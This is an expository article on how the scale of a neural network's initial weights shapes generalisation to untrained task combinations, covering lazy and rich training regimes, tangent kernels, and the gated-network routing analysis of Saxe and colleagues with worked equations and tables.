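# How the scale of a neural network's initial weights affects generalisation to new task combinations

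## Task combinations, initial weights and the two training regimes

A neural network's weights start as random numbers, and the person who builds the network chooses how large those numbers typically are. This choice, the initialisation scale, affects how fast the network learns and whether it learns at all. It can also affect how well the network handles a new pairing of things it has already learned separately, and this effect can't be seen in its accuracy on the training data.

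Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022), in *The Neural Race Reduction*, demonstrated the effect in a small artificial network that had to carry information from one of several input sources to one of several output formats. They trained the network on some of the pairings of source and format, and repeated the training from different initialisation scales. Error on the trained pairings fell to zero at every scale, but only the networks with small initial weights gave the right outputs on the omitted pairings. The training data alone cannot explain this difference, so the initial scale must affect which perfect fit the network learns.

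### Task combinations

A task combination is a task that pairs familiar parts. Suppose a network reads a whole number as digits, an English word or a Roman numeral, and must write it out in French, German or Spanish. Three notations and three languages make nine tasks. Training might cover six of them: digits into French and German, English words into German and Spanish, and Roman numerals into Spanish and French. The other three (digits into Spanish, English words into French, and Roman numerals into German) combine notations and languages that all appeared in training. Zero-shot generalisation means that the network gets these three right with no further training.

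The network can solve the six trained tasks perfectly in more than one way. It may convert every input into an internal code for the number, identical across notations, and write each language from that code. With this shared representation, it can also do the three untrained tasks. It may instead learn six separate mappings, one for each trained task. These would fit the training data equally well, but the network would have no sensible output for an untrained task such as translating digits into Spanish. Many mixtures of the two solutions are also possible, all with zero training error.

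### Random weights and gradient descent

A weight is a number that multiplies the signal passing from one unit of the network to another, and the weights between two layers form a matrix. Designers usually draw the starting weights from a bell curve centred on zero. The initialisation scale is the standard deviation of that curve, often written σ₀.

The textbook chapter *Numerical Stability and Initialization* from Dive into Deep Learning shows why the initial weights must be random. If all the weights in a layer start at the same value, every unit computes the same output and receives the same correction at each step, so a layer of 256 units acts as a single unit. The scale of the weights also matters, because a deep network multiplies signals by one matrix after another. The chapter tests this by training a network with ten hidden layers to sort pictures of clothing into ten classes. When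 the initial weights had a standard deviation of 0.01, the signal had almost vanished by the last layer, and after ten passes through the data accuracy was 10%, no better than chance. With a standard deviation of 1, the numbers overflowed at once. A standard recipe, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.09 for layers of this width, reached 85 to 87%. The puzzle about task combinations concerns scales at which training still succeeds.

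Training is mostly gradient descent. A loss function measures the error on the training examples, the gradient gives the direction in which the loss increases fastest, and each step moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction. Theorists often study gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps, because it turns training into a differential equation. In practice, the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, is more elaborate. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples at a time, and Adam and Muon also rescale the gradient before they apply it. Many training runs add weight decay, a penalty that pulls all weights towards zero throughout training, so the size of the weights depends on more than their initial values.

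### Deep linear networks, singular values and rank

Most of the exact theory on this subject concerns deep linear networks, which consist of several weight matrices multiplied together with no nonlinearity between them. The product of several matrices is another matrix, so these networks can't compute anything that a single matrix couldn't. But depth changes how they learn, because the update to each matrix depends on the current values of all the others.

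This can be followed using the singular value decomposition, which splits any matrix into independent channels. Each channel has an input direction, an output direction and a strength, called the singular value. A signal along the input direction comes out along the output direction, multiplied by the strength. The rank of the matrix is the number of channels with nonzero strength. Low-rank matrices are simple in the sense that they can be described with fewer numbers than they have entries. A 100 × 100 matrix has 10,000 entries, but if its rank is one, two lists of 100 numbers and a single strength describe it completely.

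Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*, solved the learning of a network with two weight matrices, for uncorrelated inputs and a small start in which the two matrices match. Each channel then learns on its own. If s is the strength of the channel in the training data and u is the strength the network has reached so far, then

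τ du/dt = 2u(s − u),

where τ is a time constant, the inverse of the learning rate. While u is tiny its growth is tiny too, because the rate of growth is proportional to u. The channel sits on a long plateau, rises steeply, and levels off as u nears s. The time it takes is roughly inversely proportional to s, so strong channels come first.

If two channels have strengths 4 and 1 in the data and both start at u = 0.0001, the stronger channel is half learned at 1.3τ and almost complete at 1.8τ. By then the weaker one has reached less than 0.004, and it is half learned only at 4.6τ. For a good part of training, then, the network is effectively a rank-one matrix. This tendency to fit simple structure before complex structure is called simplicity bias. In simulations, Saxe and colleagues found that nonlinear networks followed nearly the same curves on the same data, though the researchers expected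 this to depend on the problem.

A gated deep linear network is a deep linear network with switches that turn pathways on or off. The researcher chooses the switch settings for each input in advance. Each input passes through a linear network, but different inputs can pass through different ones, so the whole network can compute functions that no linear network can, such as exclusive-or. *The Neural Race Reduction* studies networks of this kind.

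### The lazy and the rich regime

A training step on one example also changes the network's output on other inputs. The neural tangent kernel measures by how much. For two inputs x and x′, it multiplies the derivative of the output at x with respect to each weight by the same derivative at x′, and sums the products over all weights. A large value means that the outputs at x and x′ depend on the same weights in the same way, so a correction for one input carries over to the other.

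*Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) introduced this kernel and proved that, as a network's layers grow infinitely wide, it settles on a fixed value that depends only on the architecture and the variance of the initial weights, and stays there throughout training. In an ordinary network, the kernel is random at the start and changes as the weights change. A network with a constant kernel is in effect a kernel machine, a much older kind of model whose output for a new input depends on fixed similarities between that input and the training examples. Training only sets how much weight each example gets.

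In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) argued that scale, rather than width, which had seemed the natural explanation, makes a network behave like its linearisation, the straight-line approximation to it at the starting weights. They called training lazy when the model and its linearisation stay close until training stops. They showed that almost any model trains lazily if its output starts near zero and is multiplied by a large enough factor. For many common networks, larger initial weights have the same effect as a larger output factor. This is because when the weights are large, a tiny relative change in them is enough to fix the error, and the linearisation stays close to the network over so short a distance.

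Chizat and colleagues also tested whether lazy training is useful. They trained a small two-layer network to imitate another network with three hidden units. It came close to zero training loss from both small and large initial weights, but its error on new inputs grew with the variance of those weights. Their image experiments look more dramatic but bear less directly on the puzzle, because the lazy network failed to fit its training data. When they forced the widened VGG-11 network into the lazy regime, its test accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, fell from 89.7% to 61.7%. Its training accuracy was only 61.0%, which Chizat and colleagues attribute to a badly conditioned linearised model.

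Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020) gave the opposite of lazy training its usual name, the rich regime, in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, which first circulated in 2019. In this regime, also known as feature learning, the network's internal representations change substantially to fit the task, and the tangent kernel changes with them. Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, associate the lazy regime with exponential learning curves, and the rich regime with S-shaped curves and biases towards low rank or sparsity.

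The two regimes are ends of a spectrum. *Get rich quick* (Kunin, Raventós and colleagues, 2024) places a training run on it by a kernel distance, which is near 0 if the kernel keeps its shape from start to finish and can rise to 1 if it does not. The balance of weight sizes between layers also matters, and can make a network lazy even when the overall scale is small. "Rich" is a loose label, since different architectures, training procedures and starting weights can all produce rich learning and still favour different features (*Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, 2025). Small initial weights may not determine which solution a network reaches. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026), small transformers (the architecture behind current language models) learned to sort lists by one of two methods, only one of which works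 on longer lists. Nearly all of those with very large initial weights learned the method that fails on longer lists, while those with very small initial weights learned the two methods about equally often.

### A model with four weights

A model with four weights shows both regimes and can be solved by hand. Its output is f = ab − cd, the target is 1, and the loss is ½(1 − f)². All four weights start at the same value w, which sets the initial scale. The output starts at 0 and the error at 1 for any w, so runs differ only in scale.

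The model is a special case of a well-studied family. Woodworth and colleagues analysed the version with many inputs, and *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) uses a network that is exactly ab − cd when it has a single input. With the pathway ab alone and a = b, an output of zero would require both weights to be zero, where the gradient vanishes and learning never begins. Subtracting a second pathway, cd, allows the two to cancel at any scale and the output to be negative. It also makes random initial weights unnecessary here, because the minus sign pushes the two pathways in different directions even though they start out identical.

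Write e = 1 − f for the current error. Gradient flow gives

da/dt = e·b, db/dt = e·a, dc/dt = −e·d, dd/dt = −e·c.

By symmetry a and b stay equal, and so do c and d. Call the first pair x and the second pair y. The equations become dx/dt = e·x and dy/dt = −e·y, so x grows at exactly the percentage rate at which y shrinks, and the product xy never changes. It was w² at the start, so it is w² at the end. Training stops when the error is zero, that is, when x² − y² = 1. These two conditions fix the final weights:

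x² = (1 + √(1 + 4w⁴)) / 2, y = w²/x.

The tangent kernel for this single input is a² + b² + c² + d². With time in units of τ, two starting scales give the following results.

| | w = 10 | w = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Final x (weights a and b) | 10.025 | 1.000 |
| Final y (weights c and d) | 9.975 | 0.0001 |
| Final output, ab − cd | 100.50 − 99.50 | 1.00 − 0.00000001 |
| Tangent kernel, start and end | 400 and 400.005 | 0.0004 and 2 |
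| Time to reach half the target | 0.0017 | 4.6 |

Training from w = 10 is lazy. Every weight moves by 0.25%, and the kernel stays constant to within about 0.001%, so the error decays as a plain exponential. The two pathways contribute equally to the change, one rising by 0.5 and the other falling by 0.5, and a large part of each still cancels the other.

Starting from w = 0.01, the weights a and b grow a hundredfold while c and d shrink by the same factor, and one pathway ends up producing the entire output. The kernel grows five-thousandfold. The output stays below a tenth of its target for the first 3.5 units of time, then climbs from 0.1 to 0.9 in a little over two more units. It reaches half its target at time 4.6, which matches the channel of strength 1 in the deep linear network above, because the product ab obeys the same equation once c and d are negligible.

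Chizat and colleagues give a test that predicts the lazy case without training the model. It multiplies the model's starting error by its curvature and divides by the square of its slope. A result far below 1 guarantees laziness. For the four-weight model the result is 1/(4w²), which is 0.0025 for w = 10 and 2,500 for w = 0.01. The 0.0025 matches the 0.25% by which each weight moved, and the two always agree for large w. A large result does not rule out laziness, but the exact solution does for w = 0.01.

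Both runs end with the same output, 1, and with only one input there are no other predictions to compare. With a second input, their predictions can differ. Each input now has its own four weights, and the model adds the two outputs to compute β₁x₁ + β₂x₂, where each β has the form ab − cd. The model is trained on a single example, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2 with target 2, which infinitely many pairs of slopes fit. If every weight starts at 10, training ends at β₁ = 0.40 and β₂ = 0.80. If every weight starts at 0.01, it ends at about 0.01 and 0.995. For a new input with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the first model predicts 0.40 and the second 0.01, though neither has any training error.

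This is an instance of a theorem of Woodworth and colleagues. Among all the perfect fits, training from very large initial weights selects the one whose slopes have the smallest sum of squares, which uses all the inputs. Training from very small initial weights selects the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, which tends to use few inputs. The kernel shows where the difference comes from. After training from small weights, it weights the second input about a hundred times as heavily as the first, and after training from large weights, it still weights them alike.

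Which fit is better depends on how many inputs matter. If only a few of many do, training from small weights takes far fewer examples. The number required grows with the logarithm of the number of inputs, whereas with large initial weights it grows in proportion to the number of inputs. If every input matters a little, the sparse solution found from small weights is the wrong one. The large-weight limit is also easier to reach, since a moderately large scale already gives its solution almost exactly, while the sparse solution can require exponentially small weights.

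The scale of the initial weights can therefore affect which of many perfect fits the network reaches, by determining whether its internal structure changes. But the four-weight model has only one task. It has no sources and formats to pair and no hidden code that two tasks could share, and nothing in it guarantees that the fit reached from small initial weights is the one that extends to missing pairings.

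### Four accounts of the effect

Researchers have explained the effect and its limits in four ways. Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen describe training as a race between pathways. A pathway that many tasks use learns from all of them, so it grows faster than a pathway that serves only one. If the weights start small, the shared pathway fits the training data before the others have grown. *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions* (2024) attributes the effect to complexity, arguing that small initial weights lead a transformer to simpler solutions and that a rule is simpler than a memorised list of trained combinations. According to the kernel theory in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* (2024), networks with fixed representations can also generalise to new combinations, because random weights preserve whatever compositional structure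 the inputs have. The statistics of the training set then determine which new combinations succeed. On a more sceptical account, small weights do favour the strongest structure in the data, but this is not enough, because that structure may mix a part that carries over to new combinations with a part that fits only the trained ones.

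## The case for small weights: shared pathways learn fastest

Saxe and colleagues describe a race between pathways. Gradient descent simultaneously strengthens all the solutions that a large network contains, and learning stops when the error reaches zero, so the solution that grows fastest contributes most to the trained network's output.

They worked this out in gated deep linear networks, where they could calculate the speed of each pathway.

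### How a gated deep linear network computes

In these networks several weight matrices can lead into or out of the same layer. The activity h of a layer v is

h_v = g_v Σ g_q W_q h_s(q),

where the sum runs over the matrices W_q that lead into the layer, and s(q) is the layer that matrix q comes from. The switch g_q turns one matrix on or off, and g_v does the same for a whole layer. The switch settings for each example are part of the dataset, like the inputs and the targets.

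A path is a chain of matrices from an input layer to an output layer. When an example opens a path, the path multiplies its input by each matrix in turn, as a deep linear network does. Closed paths contribute nothing to the output and learn nothing from the example. The switches therefore give each path its own training set, made up of the examples that open it. Saxe and colleagues showed that, with squared error and gradient flow, these training sets affect learning only through two kinds of correlation, between a path's inputs and its targets, and between the inputs of paths that are open at the same time.

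The update to each matrix is a sum of contributions from all the paths that run through it, so, other things being equal, a matrix on more paths learns faster. Saxe and colleagues call this pathway counting and base their explanation on it.

### The routing task

The routing task has M input domains and M output domains, which makes M² possible routes. Every domain contains the same items in a different form, and all routes share the same mapping from items to outputs. In the example of the three notations and three languages, M is 3, the items are whole numbers, and a route such as digits into French is one task. Training pairs each input domain with only K of the output domains, so K is 2 when six of the nine tasks are trained.

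The network has three layers of weights. Each input domain has its own first matrix, each output domain has its own last matrix, and all routes share a single hidden matrix, which is always open. For a given task, the only first and last matrices the switches open are those of the active input domain and the requested output domain. No purely linear network could do this task, because the task requires ignoring the irrelevant inputs.

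In the main simulation, Saxe and colleagues used seven input domains and seven output domains, and trained each input with four outputs. Each domain had four items, and the target for each item was a list of seven features arranged in a hierarchy. *Make Haste Slowly* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset with this structure, whose items are a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow, the animals move, the plants have roots, and each item has one feature of its own, such as flying. The data contain four channels. One carries what all the items share, one separates animals from plants, and two separate the items within each group. If every feature is 0 or 1, the channels' strengths are in the ratio 2.6 : 1.7 : 1 : 1, so the network learns the general facts first.

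### From weight matrices to two equations

On a trained route, the network computes W₃W₂W₁x, where W₁ belongs to the input domain, W₃ belongs to the output domain, and W₂ is the hidden matrix. The KM trained routes occur equally often, so each makes up 1/(KM) of the data.

For a given channel, let S be its strength in the correlation between inputs and targets, and D the variance of the inputs along its direction. If the matrices start lined up, so that a channel's output direction in one matrix is its input direction in the next, the channels stay separate. Each matrix then reduces to a single number within each channel: B₁ for an input matrix, B₂ for the hidden matrix and B₃ for an output matrix. The strength of the whole route is B₃B₂B₁, and training moves it towards S/D.

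A single route pushes B₁ by

(1/KM) · B₃B₂ · (S − B₃B₂B₁D).

The factor B₃B₂ measures how much the output changes when B₁ changes, and the bracket is the remaining error. The updates to B₂ and B₃ have the same form, each with the product of the other two numbers in front of the bracket.

The total push on a matrix depends on how many trained routes use it. An input matrix lies on K trained routes, so its total is K/(KM), or 1/M, times the common terms. The same holds for an output matrix. The hidden matrix lies on all KM trained routes, so its factor is 1. If the input and output matrices all start at the same strength, B₃ stays equal to B₁ and two equations are enough:

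τ dB₁/dt = (1/M) B₁B₂ (S − B₁²B₂D)

τ dB₂/dt = B₁² (S − B₁²B₂D).

In the example with numbers and languages, the matrix that reads digits learns from two of the six trained tasks, a third of the data, while the hidden matrix learns from all six. K cancels out of the equations because training more outputs per input puts more routes through each matrix but makes each route occur less often.

The two strengths can't grow independently. Multiplying the first equation by 2MB₁ and the second by 2B₂ makes the right-hand sides identical, so MB₁² and B₂² always change by the same amount. The difference MB₁² − B₂² therefore keeps its initial value, which Saxe and colleagues write as C. It plays the same part as the product xy in the four-weight model. Replacing B₁² by (B₂² + C)/M leaves one equation with one unknown:

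τ dB₂/dt = (1/M)(B₂² + C) [S − (1/M) B₂(B₂² + C) D].

One number per channel thus describes how the whole network learns, however many hidden units it has. When all the weights start small, C is close to zero and B₂ soon settles at about √M times B₁. With seven domains, the hidden matrix should end up about 2.6 times as strong as the input and output matrices. The simulations matched this prediction, most closely for the stronger channels.

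The reduction has two main assumptions. The first is that the input correlations and the input–target correlations share the same directions, which depends on the data. The second is that the weights start lined up with the data, which random weights do not. When Saxe and colleagues set the weights to start lined up, the predicted error curve matched the simulation exactly, and it was a good approximation in ten runs from small random weights. Jarvis and colleagues cite earlier findings that networks with small initial weights line up with the data early in training, before the error has fallen much. They treat this assumption as equivalent to assuming that the network learns features successfully.

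### Why a shared code serves untrained routes

A network with a shared code for whole numbers has already learned both steps of an untrained task such as translating digits into Spanish. It learned to turn digits into the code by translating digits into French and German, and it learned to turn the code into Spanish by translating English words and Roman numerals into Spanish.

In the equations, the strength of an untrained route is the product of an input number, the hidden number and an output number. Training on other routes has already brought each of these to its final value, so the product is S/D, as on a trained route, and the error is zero. This requires every input domain and every output domain to appear in at least one trained task.

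In the simulation with seven domains, the network gave the right output on all 21 untrained routes. Saxe and colleagues also found that an item produced much the same activity pattern in the first hidden layer whichever input domain it came from, and that this activity held no information about the domain.

Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) reproduced the result in *To Use or not to Use Muon*. They built the routing task with seven domains and trained each input with only two outputs, which covered 14 of the 49 routes. The 64-by-64 hidden matrix was large enough to store all 14 trained routes separately. Training with SGD still produced the right function on the untrained routes, but an optimiser that equalises the strength of its updates across directions did not. After SGD, the hidden matrix had a rank of about four, the number of dimensions the underlying mapping needs.

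### Private and shared pathways

The equations above describe a network whose domains already use the same hidden directions. But even though the hidden layer is always open, digits could use one set of directions in it and Roman numerals another, and the training error could still reach zero. The derivation therefore shows that a shared code works, but not that gradient descent will find one.

Saxe and colleagues compared solutions that share pathways to different degrees. At one extreme, each of the M² routes has a private pathway with its own input, hidden and output matrices. At the other, all routes use one hidden matrix. In between, groups of routes share a hidden matrix. With ten input and ten output domains, for instance, a group could consist of the four routes between two inputs and two outputs. Covering all 100 routes would then take 25 groups. All of these arrangements can fit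 the training data perfectly.

Let P be the number of tasks that pass through each hidden matrix. For simplicity, Saxe and colleagues took the case in which training covers all M² routes, so that each route makes up 1/M² of the data. The P tasks in a group come from √P inputs and go to √P outputs. A hidden matrix therefore learns from P routes, and each input or output matrix in the group learns from √P of them. Counting as before gives

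τ dB₁/dt = (√P/M²) B₁B₂ (S − B₁²B₂D)

τ dB₂/dt = (P/M²) B₁² (S − B₁²B₂D).

When P = M², these are the earlier equations for the shared network. When P = 1, every factor is 1/M² because each matrix learns from a single route. Both rates rise with P, so all of a pathway's matrices learn faster when it serves more tasks.

A real network starts with random weights that contain a little of every arrangement. Saxe and colleagues describe learning as a race because the arrangements all feed the same output and respond to the same remaining error. Once the fastest arrangement has removed the error, the others have none left to learn from and stop changing.

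### The race in numbers

The two equations for P can be solved for the early part of training to find how far the slower pathways get. The figures below are derived from that solution, not taken from the paper. The solution ignores saturation, so the bracket keeps its initial value S until a pathway has grown.

Suppose there are ten domains and B₁ starts at σ₀ in every pathway. Suppose also that each pathway starts balanced, with B₂ at the value the equations push it towards, P^(1/4) times B₁. The equation for B₁ then becomes

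τ dB₁/dt = (P^(3/4)/M²) S B₁².

P^(3/4) is 1 for a private pathway and 100^(3/4), or 31.6, for the fully shared pathway, so at equal strength the shared pathway grows about 32 times as fast.

The growth rate depends on the square of B₁, so a small pathway grows very slowly at first and then shoots up. The solution is

1/B₁(0) − 1/B₁(t) = P^(3/4) S t / (M²τ).

B₁ would become infinite when the right-hand side reaches 1/σ₀. The pathway actually levels off just before then, so this time is a good estimate of when it is fully grown, as long as σ₀ is much smaller than the pathway's final size. The table gives these times and shows how much B₁ has grown in each kind of pathway by the time the fully shared one is fully grown.

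| Tasks per pathway (P) | Pathways needed | Speed relative to a private pathway | Time to grow, in units of τ/(Sσ₀) | Growth when the shared pathway finishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 3% |
| 4 | 25 | 2.8 | 35 | 10% |
| 25 | 4 | 11 | 8.9 | 55% |
| 100 | 1 | 32 | 3.2 | complete |

When the shared pathway is fully grown, each matrix of a private pathway has moved only from σ₀ to about 1.03σ₀. The private pathway contributes the product of its three matrix values to the output, about 1.1σ₀³. For a target strength of 1, that is roughly a millionth of the output if σ₀ is 0.01 and about a thousandth if σ₀ is 0.1. Even the pathways that serve 25 tasks contribute only about 8σ₀³. The strength S changes how long the pathways take to grow but not these proportions, so the same result holds in every channel.

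The shared and private pathways add up to the right answer on a trained route, but on an untrained route the private pathway has learned nothing, so the output is wrong by about the amount it would have supplied. That amount is negligible only if the initial scale σ₀ is small. At σ₀ = 0.5 the formula gives 0.14, which is not negligible, and the formula is already unreliable because the shared pathway starts close to its final size and grows little.

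The balanced start helps the shared pathway somewhat, since its hidden matrix begins 3.2 times larger than σ₀. But the result hardly changes if every matrix in both pathways starts at σ₀. The shared pathway then takes 4.2 units of time instead of 3.2, and the private one grows by 4% instead of 3%. A private pathway could still tie with the shared one if its initial weights happened to be about 32 times as large.

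The shared pathway's speed advantage is smaller when training covers fewer routes. By the same count, with K outputs per input, the shared pathway grows K√M times as fast as a private one. For ten domains, that ratio is about 32 at K = 10 and 13 at K = 4. In simulations with ten domains, networks reliably learned the shared solution once training covered roughly 40% of the routes.

### What else can decide the race

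Sharing is only one of the things that affect how fast a pathway learns. Saxe's lecture slides, *Models of representation learning dynamics*, list three others: a stronger correlation between inputs and targets speeds learning up, larger or less balanced initial weights generally do too, and extra depth generally slows it down. In the routing task, all the competing pathways have the same depth and learn the same mapping, so sharing is the only systematic difference between them. In another task, a short private pathway might learn faster than a long shared one.

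Sharing can slow learning when the tasks conflict. Jarvis and colleagues studied a version of exclusive-or, a task in which the answer is positive if exactly one of two inputs is positive. No straight line separates the positive cases from the negative ones, so they added a third input that separates them by an adjustable margin, 2Δ, and lets a network also solve the task linearly. They then compared two gated networks. The first had one pathway for the positive examples and one for the negative examples, and the second had a private pathway for each of the four examples. In the first network, the two examples on each pathway cancel on the original inputs, so the pathway can learn only from the third input, and its channel has strength Δ/2. Each private pathway in the second network learns from all three inputs, and its channel has strength √(1/8 + Δ²/16). The private pathways therefore learn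 faster whenever Δ is below √(2/3), about 0.82.

The researchers trained an ordinary network on the same task, and its error followed the curve of whichever gated network learned faster. Speed therefore predicted the solution, consistent with the race account, but for small margins the faster solution shared less. In the routing task, all the routes carry the same mapping and reinforce one another.

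### The switches come from the researcher

One objection is that the researchers do part of the task themselves. When Saxe and colleagues test an untrained route, they open the right input and output matrices by hand, so the network never has to select digits as the input and Spanish as the output.

Saxe and colleagues write that "our analysis does not provide a mechanism to select the gating structure", and they leave inferring the best architecture and switches to future research. They describe the solution as a division of labour in which the switches encode where a signal should go and the activity encodes what the signal is. Generalisation therefore depends on someone having configured the switches properly.

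The objection limits what the result means, but it does not account for the effect of the initial scale. With large initial weights, the network had exactly the same switches, supplied by the researchers, and fitted the trained routes just as well, but it failed on the untrained ones. Suitable switches therefore make the shared solution possible but do not determine whether the network finds it. It is still unclear whether small weights would have the same benefit in a network that had to set its own switches.

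Some evidence on this comes from ReLU networks, the most common kind of ordinary network. A ReLU unit passes on its input if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise, so its own input switches it on or off. Saxe and colleagues found that a gated network with one pathway per example closely predicted how a ReLU network learns plain exclusive-or from very small weights. According to Saxe's slides, a gated network matches a ReLU network exactly only if the weights start lined up, the gated network's switches match the ReLU units' actual pattern of activity, and no unit changes the set of examples it responds to during training. For other ReLU networks with small random weights, the gated network can be a good approximation, "but not always".

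Jarvis and colleagues trained a ReLU network on a task with three contexts. Given an item and a context, the network had to produce some features that were the same in every context and others that belonged to only one. The trained network behaved like a gated network with four pathways. One was open in all three contexts, and each of the others was open in two. No unit specialised in a single context. A gated network with one pathway per context learned more slowly than the ReLU network and did not match it. The researchers proved that the four-pathway arrangement is the only one that reproduces the ReLU network's learning curve, and that it is the fastest a ReLU network with one hidden layer can implement on this task. With four and five contexts, each context pathway was open in all contexts but one, so sharing rose with the number of contexts.

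This supports the first half of the argument, that networks which set their own switches still favour fast, shared pathways. It does not test the second half, because every item appeared in every context during training, leaving no new combinations to try. The switches also still had to be supplied to the theory. To find them in an ordinary network, Jarvis and colleagues trained it first and then grouped its hidden units by when they were active. This recovered the four pathways in the three-context task, but they warn that a gated network with many pathways would be as hard to interpret as the original.

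A network can also learn its switches along with its weights. Sandbrink, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Flexible task abstractions emerge in linear networks with fast and bounded units*, describe the switches in the routing work as "static and provided as data to the network", and replace them with numbers that gradient descent updates. Their network started from small weights and trained on the tasks in long blocks, one task at a time, without labels for the current task. When the researchers kept the switches bounded and positive and let them change faster than the weights, each weight matrix specialised in one task, and the switches learned to select the right one. Without those constraints, the network kept overwriting what it had learned. The specialised network also adapted much faster to new tasks that were sums of two old ones, but it still had to train on each of these, so this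 was not zero-shot generalisation.

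## What changes when the initial weights are large

When the routing network's initial weights are large, a training step on one route hardly changes the output on any other, as the tangent kernel shows. The network therefore fails on untrained routes.

### The scale sweep in the routing network

Saxe and colleagues trained the routing network from a range of initial scales. Each weight matrix began as a random matrix whose singular values all equalled σ₀, so the entries of a 64-by-64 matrix would have a standard deviation of σ₀/8.

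Every network reached zero training error, but the shape of the loss curve depended on the size of the initial weights. With small weights, the error fell in steps separated by plateaus, as the network learned the channels of the data one after another. With large weights, it fell immediately along a smooth exponential curve. Only the networks that started with small weights had low error on untrained routes.

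The researchers also compared first-hidden-layer activity patterns for items from different input domains. They computed the dot product of each pair, which is large when two patterns are alike and near zero when they are unrelated. At small scales the domains shared a code. As the scale rose, the codes separated, until each domain had its own random, high-dimensional code left over from the initial weights.

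The equations for the shared solution also predict how similar the items' codes are to one another. In the dataset with a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, the dot product of the canary's code with the salmon's should be about a quarter of its dot product with itself, and its dot product with the oak's should be about a tenth. These proportions hold across domains as well as within them. In the large-weight network, the codes for a canary and a salmon are as unrelated as those for a canary and an oak, because the inputs are orthogonal and random weights preserve their geometry.

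*Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (2025) reports the same contrast in networks that learn exclusive-or from continuous inputs. The researchers excluded a square patch of the input space from training, and only the rich networks gave the right output there. The lazy networks had projected the inputs in random, nearly orthogonal directions, while the rich ones had learned a low-dimensional code.

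### The kernel between two routes

Under gradient flow, the output f on an input x changes at the rate

τ df/dt = average over training examples x′ of K(x, x′)(y′ − f′),

where K is the tangent kernel and y′ − f′ is the remaining error on the example x′. An untrained route has no training examples of its own. Its output can change only if K is nonzero between that route and some trained one.

Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, write the tangent kernel of a deep linear network as a sum with one term per weight matrix. The same calculation works for the routing network, because the switches only determine which matrices an example uses. Suppose x takes a route with input matrix W₁ and output matrix W₃, x′ takes a route with W₁′ and W₃′, and both routes use the hidden matrix W₂. The activities in the first hidden layer are h = W₁x and h′ = W₁′x′,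 and the kernel is the sum of three terms.

| Weight matrix | Term in the kernel | When it can be nonzero |
|---|---|---|
| Input | (x·x′) W₃W₂W₂ᵀW₃′ᵀ | Same input domain |
| Hidden | (h·h′) W₃W₃′ᵀ | Always |
| Output | (W₂h·W₂h′) I | Same output domain |

The superscript T swaps a matrix's rows and columns, and I is the identity matrix. Each term has a row for every output feature of one route and a column for every output feature of the other. The factor in brackets measures how similar the two signals are when they reach the weight matrix, and the other factor measures how similar the two paths from there to the output are. Saxe and colleagues plotted the same product h·h′ in their similarity matrices.

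### Why training does not reach an untrained route

In a layer of N units, two independent random vectors of length 1 typically have a dot product of magnitude about 1/√N, with either sign equally likely. This is 0.125 for the 64-unit hidden layer in the main routing simulation. Independent random matrices are therefore nearly orthogonal in a wide layer.

In the example with three notations and three languages, digits into Spanish is an untrained task and digits into French is a trained one. For this pair, the input and hidden terms are small because both contain the product of the Spanish and French output matrices, which are independent and random. Otherwise, the input term could be large because the tasks share the digits matrix, and the hidden term could be large because the activity h for a given number is the same in both. The output term is exactly zero because the tasks use different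 output matrices.

The task of turning Roman numerals into Spanish shares the Spanish matrix with the untrained task. Its input term is zero, and its hidden and output terms depend on how similar the network's code for the digits is to its code for the Roman numerals. These codes come from independent random matrices, so the terms are again small. The task of turning English words into German shares only the hidden matrix with the untrained task, so all its terms are zero except the hidden term, which is the product of two small numbers.

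Every trained route differs from the untrained one in at least one domain, so each term in the kernel between them is either exactly zero or contains a product of independent random weights. In a wide network with large initial weights, the kernel also stays close to its initial value throughout training. Training on digits into French changes the digits matrix, but it changes the code in directions that barely affect the Spanish output.

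The small terms that remain average to zero over many random starts, because each random matrix is as likely as its negative. They add noise to the untrained output without moving it towards the right answer, and they shrink as the layer gets wider.

The output on untrained routes therefore stays near its random initial value, which training removes only on the trained routes. This value is a product of three random matrices, with typical size σ₀³/√N. With 64 units, that is 0.001 for σ₀ = 0.2 but 1 for σ₀ = 2, as large as a typical target.

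The kernel also accounts for the smooth loss curves. For two examples on the same route, it is about 3σ₀⁴ if they are the same item (σ₀⁴ from each matrix) and zero if the items differ. The error in every channel therefore shrinks at nearly the same rate, and the network does not learn the strong channels first. This rate is proportional to σ₀⁴, so doubling the initial weights makes the error fall 16 times as fast.

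*How Infinitely Wide Neural Networks Can Benefit from Multi-task Learning* (2021) proves the output side of this argument more generally. If the kernel is fixed, does not depend on the data and treats the outputs as independent, learning one task cannot help with another. In the routing network, the input domains are also unrelated at the start, because each has its own input matrix. The failure requires both the independent outputs and the unrelated input domains. A lazily trained network can combine familiar parts if they are already shared in its fixed representation.

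### How small weights change the kernel

The relative sizes of these terms do not depend on σ₀, so a network with small initial weights starts with a kernel that is just as useless for untrained routes. The difference is that its kernel changes before the error has fallen much, which Atanasov and colleagues call silent alignment. The kernel first turns towards the directions that matter for the task while it is still small, then grows as the network fits the data.

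In one experiment, a two-layer ReLU network learned to tell handwritten zeros from ones using 1,000 whitened images, meaning images rescaled to vary equally in every direction. The network's kernel had aligned with the task by about time 50, but the loss began to fall only at about time 300. A kernel machine with the final kernel reproduced the network's predictions well, but one with the initial kernel did not.

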